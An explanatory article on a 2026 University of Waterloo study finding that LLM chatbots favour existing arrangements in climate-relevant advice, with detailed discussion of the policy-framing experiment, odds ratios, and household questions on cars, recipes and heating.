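# The University of Waterloo study of status quo bias in chatbot advice

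## What status quo bias is and what the study asked

In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada published *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* in the journal *Environmental Research Communications*. According to the university's 7 October press release, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, chatbots said yes to a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% when it was new.

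A large language model (LLM), the kind of system that chatbots run on, is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A prompt is the text a user sends it. Status quo bias means preferring an option because it is the existing one, beyond what its merits justify. For example, a person has the bias if they would keep whichever of two cars they already owned, even if money didn't matter. Keeping an old car because a new one costs too much isn't status quo bias, since the cost is a reason to keep it.

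### How the bias appears in people

Keeping what exists is often sensible, so one person's decision to keep something is little evidence of bias. Researchers look at whether choices shift when they change which option is the existing one but keep the options the same. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave the standard demonstration in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They started from the rule in ordinary economic theory that a person who ranks options by what they offer should make the same choice however the options are labeled. "Status quo" is one such label, and it applies to an option in nearly every real decision.

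A questionnaire went to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. More than three-quarters were first-year MBA students. Each question cast the student as a decision maker, such as a manager, an official or a private investor.

In the neutral version of one question, a great-uncle has left the student a large sum of money, and the student picks one of four investments. In the other versions, a good part of the inheritance is already in one of the four, and the student decides whether to leave it there or move it. The students also learned that the taxes and broker's fees on any change would be insignificant, which removed the most obvious practical reason for staying put. Samuelson and Zeckhauser wrote four of these versions, one for each investment, and no student saw more than one version of a question.

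| Investment | Share choosing it when it was the existing holding | Share choosing it when there was no existing holding | Share choosing it when another investment was the existing holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury securities | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Students chose every investment most often when it was the existing holding. But the groups were small (between 18 and 45 students for each figure in the first column), and only the municipal bonds show a gap that chance would rarely produce. The evidence for the bias comes from the whole set of questions, which also came in versions with two and three options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser made 66 comparisons like the four in the table. In 46, the option was most popular when it was the status quo, less popular when there was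 no status quo, and least popular when another option was the status quo. Some of the shifts were large, as in a question about dividing a safety budget, where 52% chose a 70–30 split when that was the current division, compared with 18% in the neutral version.

They then fitted straight lines to the pooled results. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, the lines are:

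- share choosing it when it is the existing option = 0.17 + 0.83N
- share choosing it when another option is the existing one = 0.83N

If two options would otherwise divide people evenly (N = 0.5), about 59% therefore choose the one already in place and about 41% choose the other. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. By the same formula, an option that would otherwise attract 10% of people rises to about 25%, while one that would attract 80% rises only to about 83%.

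People still respond to the merits. In another question, the students played a water commissioner dividing water between a town and its farmers during a shortage. They were told how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. The students gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when that figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Raising the earlier figure by 200,000 therefore raised the average allocation by about 50,000.

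One question measured status quo bias in terms of office rent. Some students imagined running a firm in an older building and said how much more rent they would pay to move to a newer, better-located one. Others started in the newer building and said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the older one. The landlord would cover moving costs in both cases. Without status quo bias, the two groups should value the difference between the buildings about equally. On a common scale, those who started in the older building valued it at 10.1% of the rent, and those who started in the newer one at 22.4%.

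None of these students had money at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also examined the real choices that Harvard employees made about health plans and that faculty members across the United States made about retirement investments. They found the bias in both. They expected it to be stronger outside the classroom, where people have lived with their earlier choices, defended them to others, and may not notice that there is a decision to make.

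Later researchers have mostly confirmed the result, though not for every question, so the bias is likely to vary in a study that tests several kinds of question. Xiao, Lam and colleagues, in *Revisiting status quo bias*, registered their plans in advance and repeated four of the 1988 scenarios with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found strong support in three of the four. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, had a chatbot present three of the scenarios to a total of 756 people. When the conversation before the decision was simple, two of the three scenarios gave results in line with the earlier work.

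### The same street, planned or already built

Researchers at the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin applied the method to a climate policy in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (Andersson, Timmons and colleagues, 2025). For the first of four experiments, they recruited 800 adults to match the national population by age, gender, social and economic position, and area. Everyone read about a main street in a mid-sized town, with a layout of one car lane, a cycle lane on each side, and wide pavements. Software randomly assigned 395 people to read that the street already had this layout. The other 405 read that the layout was a proposal and that the street currently carried two-way traffic.

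Both groups then rated the layout itself, which was the same for everyone, from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). They were not asked to rate the decision to build it. People gave the existing layout 5.47 on average and the planned one 4.68. Fewer than 10% rated the existing layout negatively, compared with almost 25% for the planned one.

Researchers often express a gap like this as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Here d was 0.48, which by convention is a moderate effect. The gap appeared again in the three later experiments, the last of which included people from a second country. Combining three of the four studies gives a d of 0.49. In that combined estimate, whether the street was planned or built made more difference to people's ratings than whether they drove or cycled, even though drivers and cyclists have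 an obvious stake in how a street is laid out.

Andersson and colleagues also tried to explain the gap. Scores on questionnaires about resistance to change, fear of losses and dislike of uncertainty did not account for it. However, the two groups wanted different information. Those who read about the plan asked more often about effects on local businesses (70% against 55%) and about how long construction would take, and less often about community health (19% against 29%). In a later experiment, people listed their thoughts in the order they came. Among those who read about the existing street, 79% listed favourable thoughts first or had an even balance, compared with 56% of those who read about the plan. Andersson and colleagues connect this to Query Theory, a psychological account in which people judge an option by asking themselves questions and searching their memory for answers, with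 earlier questions carrying more weight. A proposal seems to make people ask first what could go wrong.

The study's wording has a weakness that may explain some of the gap between the two groups. People who read about the plan learned that car parking spaces outside the shops would become bike parking, while people who read about the existing street learned that it had bike parking but not what had been there before. Only the first group was therefore told about a specific loss. This is hard to avoid, because describing a change usually means describing what it replaces.

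Other policy experiments had results similar to the Dublin ones. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* cites work by Lang and colleagues (2021), who found people much less willing to pay higher electricity bills for a new emissions policy than to keep paying for one already in force. *The role of status quo bias in controversial transport policies* (2024) reports that participants preferred each transport policy when it was the existing arrangement and supported it less when it was the alternative.

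### What the method can establish

The inheritance question and the street layout rely on the same inference. Two similar groups face the same options, and the only intended difference is which option is already in place. If the groups choose differently, the status quo label is the likely cause. The researchers do not need to know which investment or street is best. This is a great advantage in policy, where people disagree about the right answer and a test that assumed one would convince only those who already agreed with it.

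The inference applies only to the group, not to any one member, since a person who wanted to keep the existing street might also have wanted it if it had been presented as a plan. It doesn't explain why the label matters. It is also less reliable when the two texts match less closely, as the parking spaces show.

Chatbots suit this method better than people in one respect, because an LLM can answer every version of a question in separate conversations. A student who answered the inheritance question four times, with a different existing holding each time, would soon see what the researchers were testing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave each student only one version. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) describes an experiment that put the 1988 question about the safety budget to simulated decision makers. Each of them answered four versions, with a different existing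 division of the money in each. All the models showed considerable status quo bias, though GPT-4o showed less than the others.

The Waterloo study was therefore not the first to look for status quo bias in LLMs, but the university says it was the first paper to apply the concept to the climate advice they give. In the earlier experiments, the students and simulated decision makers chose for themselves within the story, whereas the Waterloo chatbots advised someone else who had a decision to make. The chatbots had no possessions of their own at stake, so explanations that depend on a person's attachment to what they own do not easily apply to them.

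### Why the researchers chose climate advice

In most areas a mild preference for the familiar does little harm and may do some good. Wynes gave proven medical advice as an example of where it could be welcome, but added that "climate is where we really do need change." ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) argues that present arrangements produce high emissions. Most of the cars, furnaces and rules now in use date from a time when emissions mattered less to the people who chose them. An adviser that favours whatever exists will therefore favour high emissions, even if it has no view about the climate. If enough people ask, a small bias in each answer could slow the change in what households buy and what governments adopt.

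The argument holds only if chatbots favour the existing option, that option is the high-emitting one, and people act on what chatbots tell them. The Waterloo experiments address the first condition. The third is still unsettled for purchases, and the university says the researchers intend to track whether people come to rely on AI when they buy things.

The second holds for a petrol car or a gas furnace but not for everything, because some of what already exists is climate policy. A cycle lane that people opposed as a plan benefits from the same bias once it is built, and Andersson and colleagues note that congestion charges often become more popular after they start. A chatbot with a status quo bias would tend to advise against both introducing a carbon tax and repealing an existing one. The bias works against the climate only to the extent that high-emitting arrangements outnumber low-emitting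 ones, which they currently do in most places.

To test whether chatbot advice has a status quo bias, Wynes, Shah and Milardović wrote 7,548 queries in four domains: policy trade-offs, vehicle purchases, recipes and home heating. Nearly two-thirds of the queries (4,800) were about policy trade-offs. They put each query to at least six of 11 LLMs, for a total of 54,888 prompts.

"Status quo" does not mean quite the same thing in all four domains. In a policy question it is the plan already in force, which is close to what Samuelson and Zeckhauser meant. The press release also uses the term more loosely, for advice that favours what is "common or popular". The common option can differ from the existing one. A petrol car may be the common choice in a country, but it would be a change for a user who already drives an electric one. With recipes it is hard to say what the existing option would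 be, unless it is whatever most people cook. According to ScholarPeer, the policy dilemmas were the controlled part of the study, in which only the framing could vary, while some of the other queries were meant to sound like everyday questions.

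## The policy experiment: one trade-off, framed as new or as existing

In one of the policy dilemmas, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate. The pause would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In a second version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

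The first version is the new framing and the second is the existing framing. The birds, the turbines and the 1% are the same in both. If a chatbot's advice depended only on those facts, it would support the pause in both versions or oppose it in both.

### Building the prompts

Wynes, Shah and Milardović wrote dilemmas on four topics: animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They gave the user one of three roles, such as political staffer, and phrased each dilemma in two ways, which made 24 scenarios in total.

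The researchers then varied the size of the trade-off in each of the 24 scenarios, using every whole percentage from 1 to 100. They framed each version once as new and once as existing, which made 4,800 prompts (24 × 100 × 2). Six chatbots answered every prompt, giving 28,800 answers.

The range of sizes matters because a single size could have made the decision too easy. A pause that gives up 1% of the emissions savings loses little, while one that gives up 100% would cancel all of the turbines' climate benefit. At either extreme, an adviser who weighs the trade-off might give the same answer under both framings. With all 100 sizes, some prompts should present a close decision.

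Each prompt that presents the trade-off as new has a counterpart that presents it as existing, with the same topic, role, phrasing and size. The six chatbots produced 14,400 pairs of answers, and none of those four features can explain a difference within a pair.

The experiment is less varied than its 28,800 answers might suggest. They all come from 24 scenarios on four topics, and within a scenario and framing, only a percentage changes from one prompt to the next. Testing more percentages would measure the bias in these scenarios more precisely but reveal little about other policies. By comparison, *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a study of whether models steer advice toward their own opinions, put 220 contested questions to six models.

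The framing also changes the question being asked. In the turbine example, the staffer asks whether to introduce the pause in one version and whether to repeal it in the other, so the chatbot's answer amounts to "no" both times. A chatbot that tended to answer "no" to everything would give the same two answers, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes such a tendency in other models.

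### Sorting the answers

A separate AI model sorted the answers into "proceed" (advice to adopt a new plan or keep an existing one), "backtrack" (advice to reject a new plan or repeal an existing one) and "unclear". One of the three researchers then checked a sample by hand.

In the turbine example, "no, don't introduce it" counts as backtrack and "no, don't repeal it" counts as proceed. The University of Waterloo reports that models "said 'yes'" to 70% of the plans already in place. That fairly describes the models' position on the plans, but in a case like the turbines, a chatbot supports the existing plan by answering "no" when asked whether to repeal it.

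This makes the existing framing the harder one to sort, so the hand check matters most there. Counting "no, don't repeal it" as opposition to the plan would make the bias look smaller than it is, and counting "yes, repeal it" as support would make it look larger. Mistakes that were equally common in both framings and both directions would only shrink the measured gap. For example, if the sorting model put 5% of answers in the opposite group at random, a true gap of 40 percentage points would be measured as 36.

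An answer belongs to the third group, unclear, if the chatbot lists points on both sides and leaves the decision to the user. Answers other than "proceed" can therefore be either "backtrack" or unclear, so the share of "backtrack" answers may be lower than their combined share.

### What the chatbots advised

Across all scenarios and sizes, the proceed rate was about 70% in the existing framing and about 34% in the new framing.

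The 36-point gap means that in at least 36% of the pairs, or about 5,200 of the 14,400, the chatbot said to proceed when the plan was framed as existing but not when it was framed as new. The share is higher if some pairs went the other way, because those pairs would shrink the gap. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ by chance. But chance alone should produce about as many differences in one direction as in the other, so it would not leave a gap this large.

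The gap is about twice the one Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in people. By their formula, an option gained 17 points when it was the existing one, compared with when an alternative was. The comparison is rough because their students answered different questions and chose for themselves, but the chatbots' bias is not much weaker than the human one.

The gap can also be read as a difference in how much of the emissions savings a chatbot would give up to protect the birds. Suppose a chatbot supports the pause when the loss is at or below some limit and opposes it when the loss is larger. Each whole percentage appears once, so the chatbot's proceed rate equals its limit. A chatbot with rates of 34% and 70% would accept losing up to 34% of the savings to start protecting the birds, and up to 70% to continue protecting them.

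Real answers are unlikely to be this orderly, and the limit can vary a lot between scenarios. The chatbot in the turbine example rejected the new pause at a cost of 1%, the smallest the experiment tested. By the same logic, its limit for that plan was below 1%.

The two averages also give every trade-off size equal weight. Half of the prompts involve a trade-off of more than 50%, though few governments consider a bird protection measure that would eliminate most of a wind farm's climate benefit. The 70% and 34% averages therefore show that framing matters across the whole range, but not how often a chatbot would support a typical policy.

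### Differences between chatbots

Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, which ScholarPeer takes as a sign that the chatbots share the bias. Such figures usually measure how much the chatbots differed in their overall tendency to say "proceed". If this one does too, it is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it seems. Suppose one chatbot said "proceed" 52% of the time in both framings, while another said it 88% of the time for existing plans and 16% for new ones. Their overall rates would be identical, and together they would average 70% for existing plans and 34% for new ones, but only the second would have the bias.

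This is less of a worry because the models responded similarly, according to the University of Waterloo, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern as the original six.

*Advising or Convincing?* found much larger differences between models, but it measured how they respond to a user's opinion, not whether they favor the status quo. Its researchers first made each model choose a side on a question, then presented a user who leaned one way and asked for advice. On public policy, the six models ranged from almost always going along with the user, to pressing their own view, to declining to take a side. Models could differ that much in this respect and still share a preference for the status quo.

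Companies replace their models every few months, so people in December 2026 are probably not using the six chatbots in the main experiment. The results from the two newer models are the best direct evidence that the bias has lasted. Wynes also says that "even the new ones" have blind spots.

There is some reason to expect the trend to continue. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of LLMs experiments from psychology and economics on human biases. Larger or more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do. On questions about beliefs, the large advanced models often answered rationally. People have status quo bias, and choosing between birds and emissions savings is closer to a preference, since no calculation settles it. However, GPT-4o showed less of the bias than the other models in the earlier experiment with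 simulated decision makers, so the trend may not hold for every kind of question.

Bini and colleagues also found that telling models to decide rationally reduces their biases. Wynes instead suggests that users ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This would give them arguments that the first answer may have left out, though these arguments would be deliberately one-sided.

### Why the odds ratio is 7.5

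ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to proceed were on average 7.5 times higher in the existing framing. The odds of an outcome are how often it happens divided by how often it doesn't:

- existing framing: 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33
- new framing: 34 ÷ 66 = 0.52
- odds ratio: 2.33 ÷ 0.52 = about 4.5

Rounding does not explain the difference between 4.5 and 7.5. The exact rates could be anywhere from 69.5% to 70.5% and from 33.5% to 34.5%, and the odds ratio would still be between 4.3 and 4.7.

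The figure of 7.5 most likely comes from a logistic regression, the usual method for outcomes with two possible values. A regression can estimate the effect of framing while holding other things constant, such as the scenario, the size of the trade-off and the chatbot. In effect, it compares existing plans with new plans of the same kind. This usually gives a larger odds ratio than the overall averages do, even when the two framings are perfectly matched.

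The invented figures below show how this happens. Chatbots tend to resist half of the plans and favour the other half.

| Plans | Proceed rate when new | Proceed rate when existing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that chatbots resist | 11% | 48% | 7.5 |
| Plans that chatbots favour | 57% | 91% | 7.5 |
| All plans together | 34% | about 70% | about 4.4 |

The gap is between 34 and 37 points in every row, but the odds ratio is much lower in the last row. A rise of a given number of points multiplies the odds by more near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the scale. A rise from 57% to 91% ends close to the top, and a rise from 11% starts close to the bottom. Averaging the two kinds of plan moves both rates toward the middle, so the odds ratio is smaller. In this example, 7.5 is the correct odds ratio for either kind of plan, and 4.4 is correct for the whole collection.

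Differences between the chatbots could explain only a little of this drop. If the 6.2% is the measure such regressions usually give, averaging over chatbots would lower an odds ratio of 7.5 only to about 7.0. Most of the remaining drop would have to come from the scenarios and the sizes, which is plausible because plans that cost 1% and plans that cost 100% should get very different advice.

The unclear answers may also contribute. Suppose 16% of the answers in each framing were unclear, and the regression excluded them while the 70% and 34% figures included them. The odds of proceeding rather than backtracking would then be 70 ÷ 14 = 5 for existing plans and 34 ÷ 50 = 0.68 for new ones, a ratio of about 7.4.

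### "7.5 times more likely"

An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of percentages. A subheading in DeWeerdt's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026), an article in *Anthropocene* magazine, describes models as "7.5 times more likely" to advise "stay the course" than "change," which is wrong in two ways.

First, it treats odds as likelihoods. The chatbots said proceed to 34% of new plans, so 7.5 times as likely would mean 255%, which is impossible. They were about 2.1 times as likely to say proceed when the plan already existed (70 ÷ 34). The University of Waterloo correctly writes "double the frequency", and ScholarPeer warns that 7.5 is "a different and bigger-sounding measure."

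Second, the subheading wrongly compares two kinds of advice, whereas the odds ratio compares the same advice, to proceed, under two framings. Chatbots advised keeping existing plans 70% of the time and rejecting new ones at most 66% of the time. Each framing accounts for half of the prompts, so chatbots advised staying the course at most 68% of the time overall. If every answer other than "proceed" meant "backtrack", that advice was about 2.1 times as common as advice to change. For the subheading to be right, advice to stay the course would have had to make up 88% of the total.

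The mistake matters because it understates how often a chatbot would advise a user to make a change. At 88%, a chatbot would almost never recommend one, but in the experiment it recommended adopting about one new plan in three.

### Whether the bias harms the climate

In the turbine example, the bias favours emissions cuts when the pause is new and opposes them when it already exists. Advice against a new pause keeps the turbines running and preserves their full emissions savings, while advice to keep an existing pause gives up 1% of them. DeWeerdt's headline suggests that the bias works against climate action, which in this example is true only of the existing pause.

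The effect depends both on the framing and on what the plan does:

| Type of plan | When the plan is new | When the plan already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts emissions | Bias raises emissions | Bias lowers emissions |
| Gives up some emissions cuts for another goal, like the turbine pause | Bias lowers emissions | Bias raises emissions |

Wynes, Shah and Milardović used the two framings equally often, which is the right way to detect the bias but doesn't show how often each case arises outside the experiment. If all of their plans were like the turbine pause, the bias would not change the overall balance. The chatbots would say to proceed with 52% of the plans on average, the same as if they had given that rate in both framings, and the emissions saved by rejecting new plans would be offset by the extra emissions from keeping old ones.

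The bias therefore harms the climate only if, in the questions people really ask, it raises emissions more often or in more important cases than it lowers them. The University of Waterloo includes this condition when it says progress is at risk "if the status quo favours high emissions."

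## The household questions: cars, recipes and home heating

The household questions in the Waterloo study cover decisions many people make, such as buying a car, replacing a furnace or choosing what to cook for dinner.

| Question | What the chatbots suggested | Sign of status quo bias |
|---|---|---|
| Which car to buy, by the user's old car | An electric car was 4.1 times more likely if the old car was electric | Tentative |
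| Which car to buy, by the user's country | Fewer electric cars than people there already buy, almost everywhere | Yes, according to Wynes |
| What to cook | 40% of recipes were vegetarian or vegan | No strong sign |
| How to heat a home | 21% of suggestions were heat pumps | No strong sign |

### Looser questions, weaker tests

Some of the study's queries are worded as people ordinarily write to a chatbot. This makes the answers a better guide to what real users see, but it weakens the test for bias. The study paired each policy dilemma with a version that differed only in its framing, but a question about dinner has no obvious counterpart. Judging whether 40% is too few vegetarian recipes therefore requires some idea of the right percentage.

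The household questions account for 2,748 of the study's 7,548 queries. Each one most likely went to six chatbots, for 16,488 answers, while the two newer models from 2026 answered only the policy questions. This split matches the study's total of 54,888 prompts, since six chatbots answering every query would give 45,288 answers and two more answering the 4,800 policy queries would add 9,600. If that is right, the evidence that the bias persists in newer models doesn't extend to cars, recipes or heating.

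### When the user's old car is electric

One comparison in the car questions resembles the policy experiment, because the user's old car serves as the existing option. ScholarPeer reports that chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, and that the researchers call this result tentative.

The figure in "4.1 times more likely" is probably an odds ratio, although the phrase would ordinarily compare two rates. Wynes, Shah and Milardović used an odds ratio to measure the effect of framing in the policy experiment, so it would be natural to use one for the cars too. Writers also often describe odds ratios as likelihoods, as DeWeerdt did with the policy figure of 7.5. And a ratio of rates could be 4.1 only if chatbots suggested electric cars to fewer than a quarter of the other users, since four times any larger share would exceed 100%.

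If 4.1 is an odds ratio, the practical difference depends on how often chatbots suggest electric cars to everyone else:

| Rate for users with other cars | Rate for users with an electric car | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 |

The differences are large even in the last row, but they are not entirely due to status quo bias, because a person's old car is evidence of that person's circumstances. Someone who has lived with an electric car probably has somewhere to charge it and drives distances it can cover, which are good reasons to recommend another one.

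Home charging alone could produce a sizeable odds ratio. Suppose an electric car is the best choice for 60% of people who can charge at home and for 10% of people who can't. Suppose also that 90% of electric car owners can charge at home, compared with 50% of other drivers. An electric car would then be best for 55% of the owners and 35% of the others. A chatbot that recommended electric cars at exactly these rates would have no status quo bias, yet its odds ratio would be about 2.3. Under these invented figures, home charging would explain a good part of the result, but not all of it.

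A chatbot might recommend an electric car to a user who already owns one because owning it suggests that the user is an environmentalist. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in LLMs, found that models shift their answers to match the ideological position a user states.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser avoided this problem in their inheritance question. The great-uncle had chosen the existing investment, so it wasn't evidence of what suited the student. A car question could work the same way if a relative had given the user the old car, or if every version included the fact that the user could charge at home. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of status quo bias.

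An old petrol car is less informative than an old electric one. Its owner may have bought it before any suitable electric model was on sale, so it is weak evidence of whether an electric car would suit them now. If chatbots treat an old petrol car as a strong reason to buy another, that would be closer to the bias Wynes is worried about. An odds ratio can't separate this from the effect of owning an electric car, since it only compares the two groups.

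### Comparing the advice with sales

Chatbots also recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were from Norway than to users from Canada, so they took local conditions into account. But the University of Waterloo reports that in both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. Wynes says the same was true in "almost every jurisdiction".

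Fully electric cars made up about 96% of new cars registered in Norway in 2025, according to the Norwegian Road Federation. In Canada, fully electric cars and plug-in hybrids together made up roughly one in ten new cars that year, down from about one in seven in 2024, according to Statistics Canada.

A good adviser's recommendations don't have to match sales, though sales are an attractive benchmark because they are public and show what real buyers chose. Suppose an electric car is the best choice for 30% of buyers, and users ask which car to buy without giving any details that show whether they are in that group. A petrol car is the likelier fit for each of these users, so an adviser who always names the likeliest fit would never recommend an electric car to them.

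This adviser would be right 70% of the time. An adviser who matched the market, by recommending electric cars to a random 30% of users, would be right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), because many of the electric cars would go to people who needed a petrol car and the reverse. The same calculation gives different results as the share changes:

| Buyers best served by an electric car | Electric share of advice, naming the likeliest fit | How often that advice is right | How often advice that matches the market is right |
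|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 58% |
| 96% | 100% | 96% | 92% |

If sales are a fair guide to what suits people, the first row is close to Canada and the last is close to Norway. An unbiased adviser's recommendation rate could be well below the sales share in Canada but would be above it in Norway, so a rate below the sales share in Norway is much harder to explain as sensible advice to a stranger.

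A better adviser than either would ask about the user's driving and parking before naming a car. The example also assumes that the question reveals nothing about the user, though real questions usually reveal something. People who have already decided on an electric car tend to say so and ask which one to get, so the open questions come from everyone else. If 10 of 100 Canadian buyers will buy an electric car and five of those ask for one from the start, only five of the 95 who ask an open question will buy one. The right benchmark for their questions is therefore about 5%. In Norway, if 96 of 100 buyers will buy an electric car and 60 of them ask for one from the start, 36 of the remaining 40 will still buy one, or 90%. This correction also matters far more in Canada, where it halves the sales figure.

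Another problem, which affects Norway more, is that chatbots often answer a shopping question with a short list of models, and such lists usually include some variety. Wynes describes the result as recommending "fewer EV models" than are being sold. If a chatbot suggested five cars to a Norwegian and only one was a hybrid, 80% of its suggestions would be electric, compared with 96% of sales. To match the market, it could include only one car in 25 that wasn't fully electric. Sales figures also count every unit sold of a bestseller that a list names only once. The list format alone could explain a small shortfall in Norway, but not a large one.

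Sales are also an imperfect guide to which car is best, because taxes, rebates, waiting times and any status quo bias among buyers affect them. Even buyers who want to cut emissions can choose badly. Someone who doesn't need a car won't reduce emissions by buying an electric one, but the purchase still counts as a sale. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) note that people who are concerned about the climate often misjudge which actions cut emissions most. They recruited 1,201 such people to test whether a chatbot that personalised its answers could help.

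Wynes also applies a different standard when he says the models work at a "slower pace of change than is needed". By that standard, even advice that exactly matched current sales would be too slow. This is a reasonable view of climate policy, but the standard doesn't measure status quo bias, because a chatbot could recommend too few electric cars for the climate without giving extra weight to the existing option.

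### Old information about a new market

The university's press release describes the chatbots as favouring what is "common or popular". That description fits Norway poorly, because electric cars are by far the most popular new cars there, and a chatbot that simply favoured popular choices would recommend them to almost everyone. A chatbot might be favouring the petrol and diesel cars that some Norwegians still own over the electric cars that sell best, or its information about what is popular might be wrong.

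LLMs learn about cars from text written over many years, and much of it describes an older market. Fully electric cars were only about 54% of new cars in Norway in 2020. A chatbot that relied on information from that year would recommend far fewer electric cars than Norwegians now buy, even if it had no preference for existing options. Text about other countries could have a similar effect, because most English writing about buying a car comes from places where petrol cars outsell electric ones.

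Canada is less straightforward because electric cars' share of sales fell there in 2025. A chatbot's information from 2024 would therefore overstate their current popularity. Only older text, from when few Canadians bought electric cars, would lead it to recommend them less often than Canadians now buy them.

Informal tests by car buyers and journalists suggest that chatbots do have trouble keeping up. Meyers (2025), a blogger who looks for a suitable electric car about once a year, asked the free versions of several chatbots to list every fully electric compact SUV on sale in the United States that met a set of requirements, including all-wheel drive, a sunroof that opens and a range of at least 250 miles. Only the Volvo EX40 qualified, and no chatbot listed it. One, You.com, mentioned the car almost in passing as the XC40 Recharge, a name Volvo had dropped the year before.

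The old name clearly comes from outdated information. The other mistakes are harder to interpret, because all but one of the chatbots also listed cars that failed the requirements, which could just be careless searching. Meyers repeated the exercise a year later and concluded in *My 2026 EV and AI-Chatbot-as-Search-Assistant Roundup* (2026) that chatbots "are still terrible search assistants". A chatbot that overlooks electric models will recommend fewer of them, though in these tests it had no opportunity to suggest a petrol car instead.

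Fast Charge's *I test how AI responds to EV myths* found something similar with charging points. Gemini and Grok gave the correct number, 87,000, or came close to it. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity were far off, and ChatGPT's figure was around 55,000. Charging networks have been growing, so an outdated source would produce an undercount like this one. Someone who believed it might think charging is harder than it is.

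The same test makes it less likely that chatbots recommend too few electric cars because of a negative view of them. Their answers about fires, prices, battery reliability and range were positive and reassuring, and their errors were mainly on questions that needed a specific number. But a chatbot could correct myths about electric cars well and still suggest a petrol car by default when a stranger asks what to buy.

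Researchers could test the old-information explanation by putting current sales figures and a list of available models in the prompt. If the shortfall disappeared, the chatbots had mostly lacked information. If it remained, a preference for the familiar would be more plausible. A chatbot with old information needs better access to new sources, but one with status quo bias could read the latest figures and still recommend what people used to buy.

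### Recipes

About 40% of the recipes chatbots suggested were vegetarian or vegan. According to ScholarPeer, Wynes, Shah and Milardović saw no strong sign of status quo bias in this. At first sight, the suggestions even seem to lean towards change, since vegetarians are a small minority in most countries.

The share of meals cooked without meat would be a better comparison than the share of people who are vegetarian, because people who eat meat also eat plenty of meals without it. If meat appeared in 80% of the dinners people cook, 40% vegetarian recipes would be twice the usual share. If it appeared in only half of them, 40% would be slightly low. A different mix of requests could also move the 40% a long way in either direction, because a request for something to do with chicken thighs will nearly always produce a meat recipe, while a request for a quick pasta often won't.

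A paired test like the one with the old cars would also have problems with recipes. If a user said their family usually eats meat, or usually eats vegetarian food, the chatbot would probably suggest more of the same. That would be hard to call a bias, because what people usually eat is good evidence of what they like, and for a vegetarian it may be a firm rule. Recipes also lack much of what makes people hesitate over a policy or a car, since it is easy to try a new dish once and go back to the old ones.

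The vegetarian share is only a rough guide to emissions. Replacing beef with chicken greatly reduces a meal's emissions but leaves the vegetarian share unchanged, and a vegetarian dish with a lot of cheese can have higher emissions than one with chicken. A chatbot could therefore favour high-emitting meals, or steer people away from them, without changing the 40% vegetarian share.

### Home heating

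Heat pumps made up 21% of the heating suggestions. A heat pump uses electricity to move heat into a building from the outside air or ground, and it usually causes much lower emissions than a gas or oil furnace. ScholarPeer again reports no strong sign of status quo bias.

Whether 21% is high or low depends on what it is compared with. Suppose heat pumps heat 10% of a country's homes but make up 40% of new heating systems sold there. A chatbot that suggested them 21% of the time would be ahead of the status quo as measured by homes but behind it as measured by sales, as the chatbots were with electric cars. A car study and a heating study that used different benchmarks could therefore reach opposite conclusions about chatbots that behaved the same way.

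Heating also involves higher switching costs than the other decisions. A house with a gas furnace already has the pipes and ducts for one, while a heat pump may need new wiring or larger radiators. Replacing the furnace with another one can therefore be cheaper, and an unbiased adviser would sometimes recommend it.

A short question about home heating rarely includes enough detail to determine which system suits the household. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), which had LLMs stand in for people answering a survey about heating, provided much more. The prompt described a person's attitudes to the environment, money and power over others, and how far they agreed that the bills and maintenance would be affordable and that a greener system would meet their needs. A chatbot answering an everyday question must do so without most of this information, so a modest share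 of heat pump recommendations could reflect caution about an unknown house.

For both recipes and heating, "no strong sign" of the bias does not prove that it is absent. Neither percentage has an agreed right answer to compare it with. This is probably a bigger limitation than chance, since the three household domains average about 5,500 answers each. Still, one might expect a bias as strong and general as the one in the policy experiment to show up here, and the fact that it did not clearly do so suggests that it depends on the kind of question. People's status quo bias varies in a similar way. Xiao and colleagues found little support for it in one of their four scenarios.

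### The headline and the results

The university's headline, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, covers every kind of advice. In its press release, the university also claims that chatbots often advise against the changes that households and decision makers need to make for the climate. The policy experiment supports this claim for decision makers, but only for plans where the existing option is the high-emitting one. Among the household questions, only those about cars support it.

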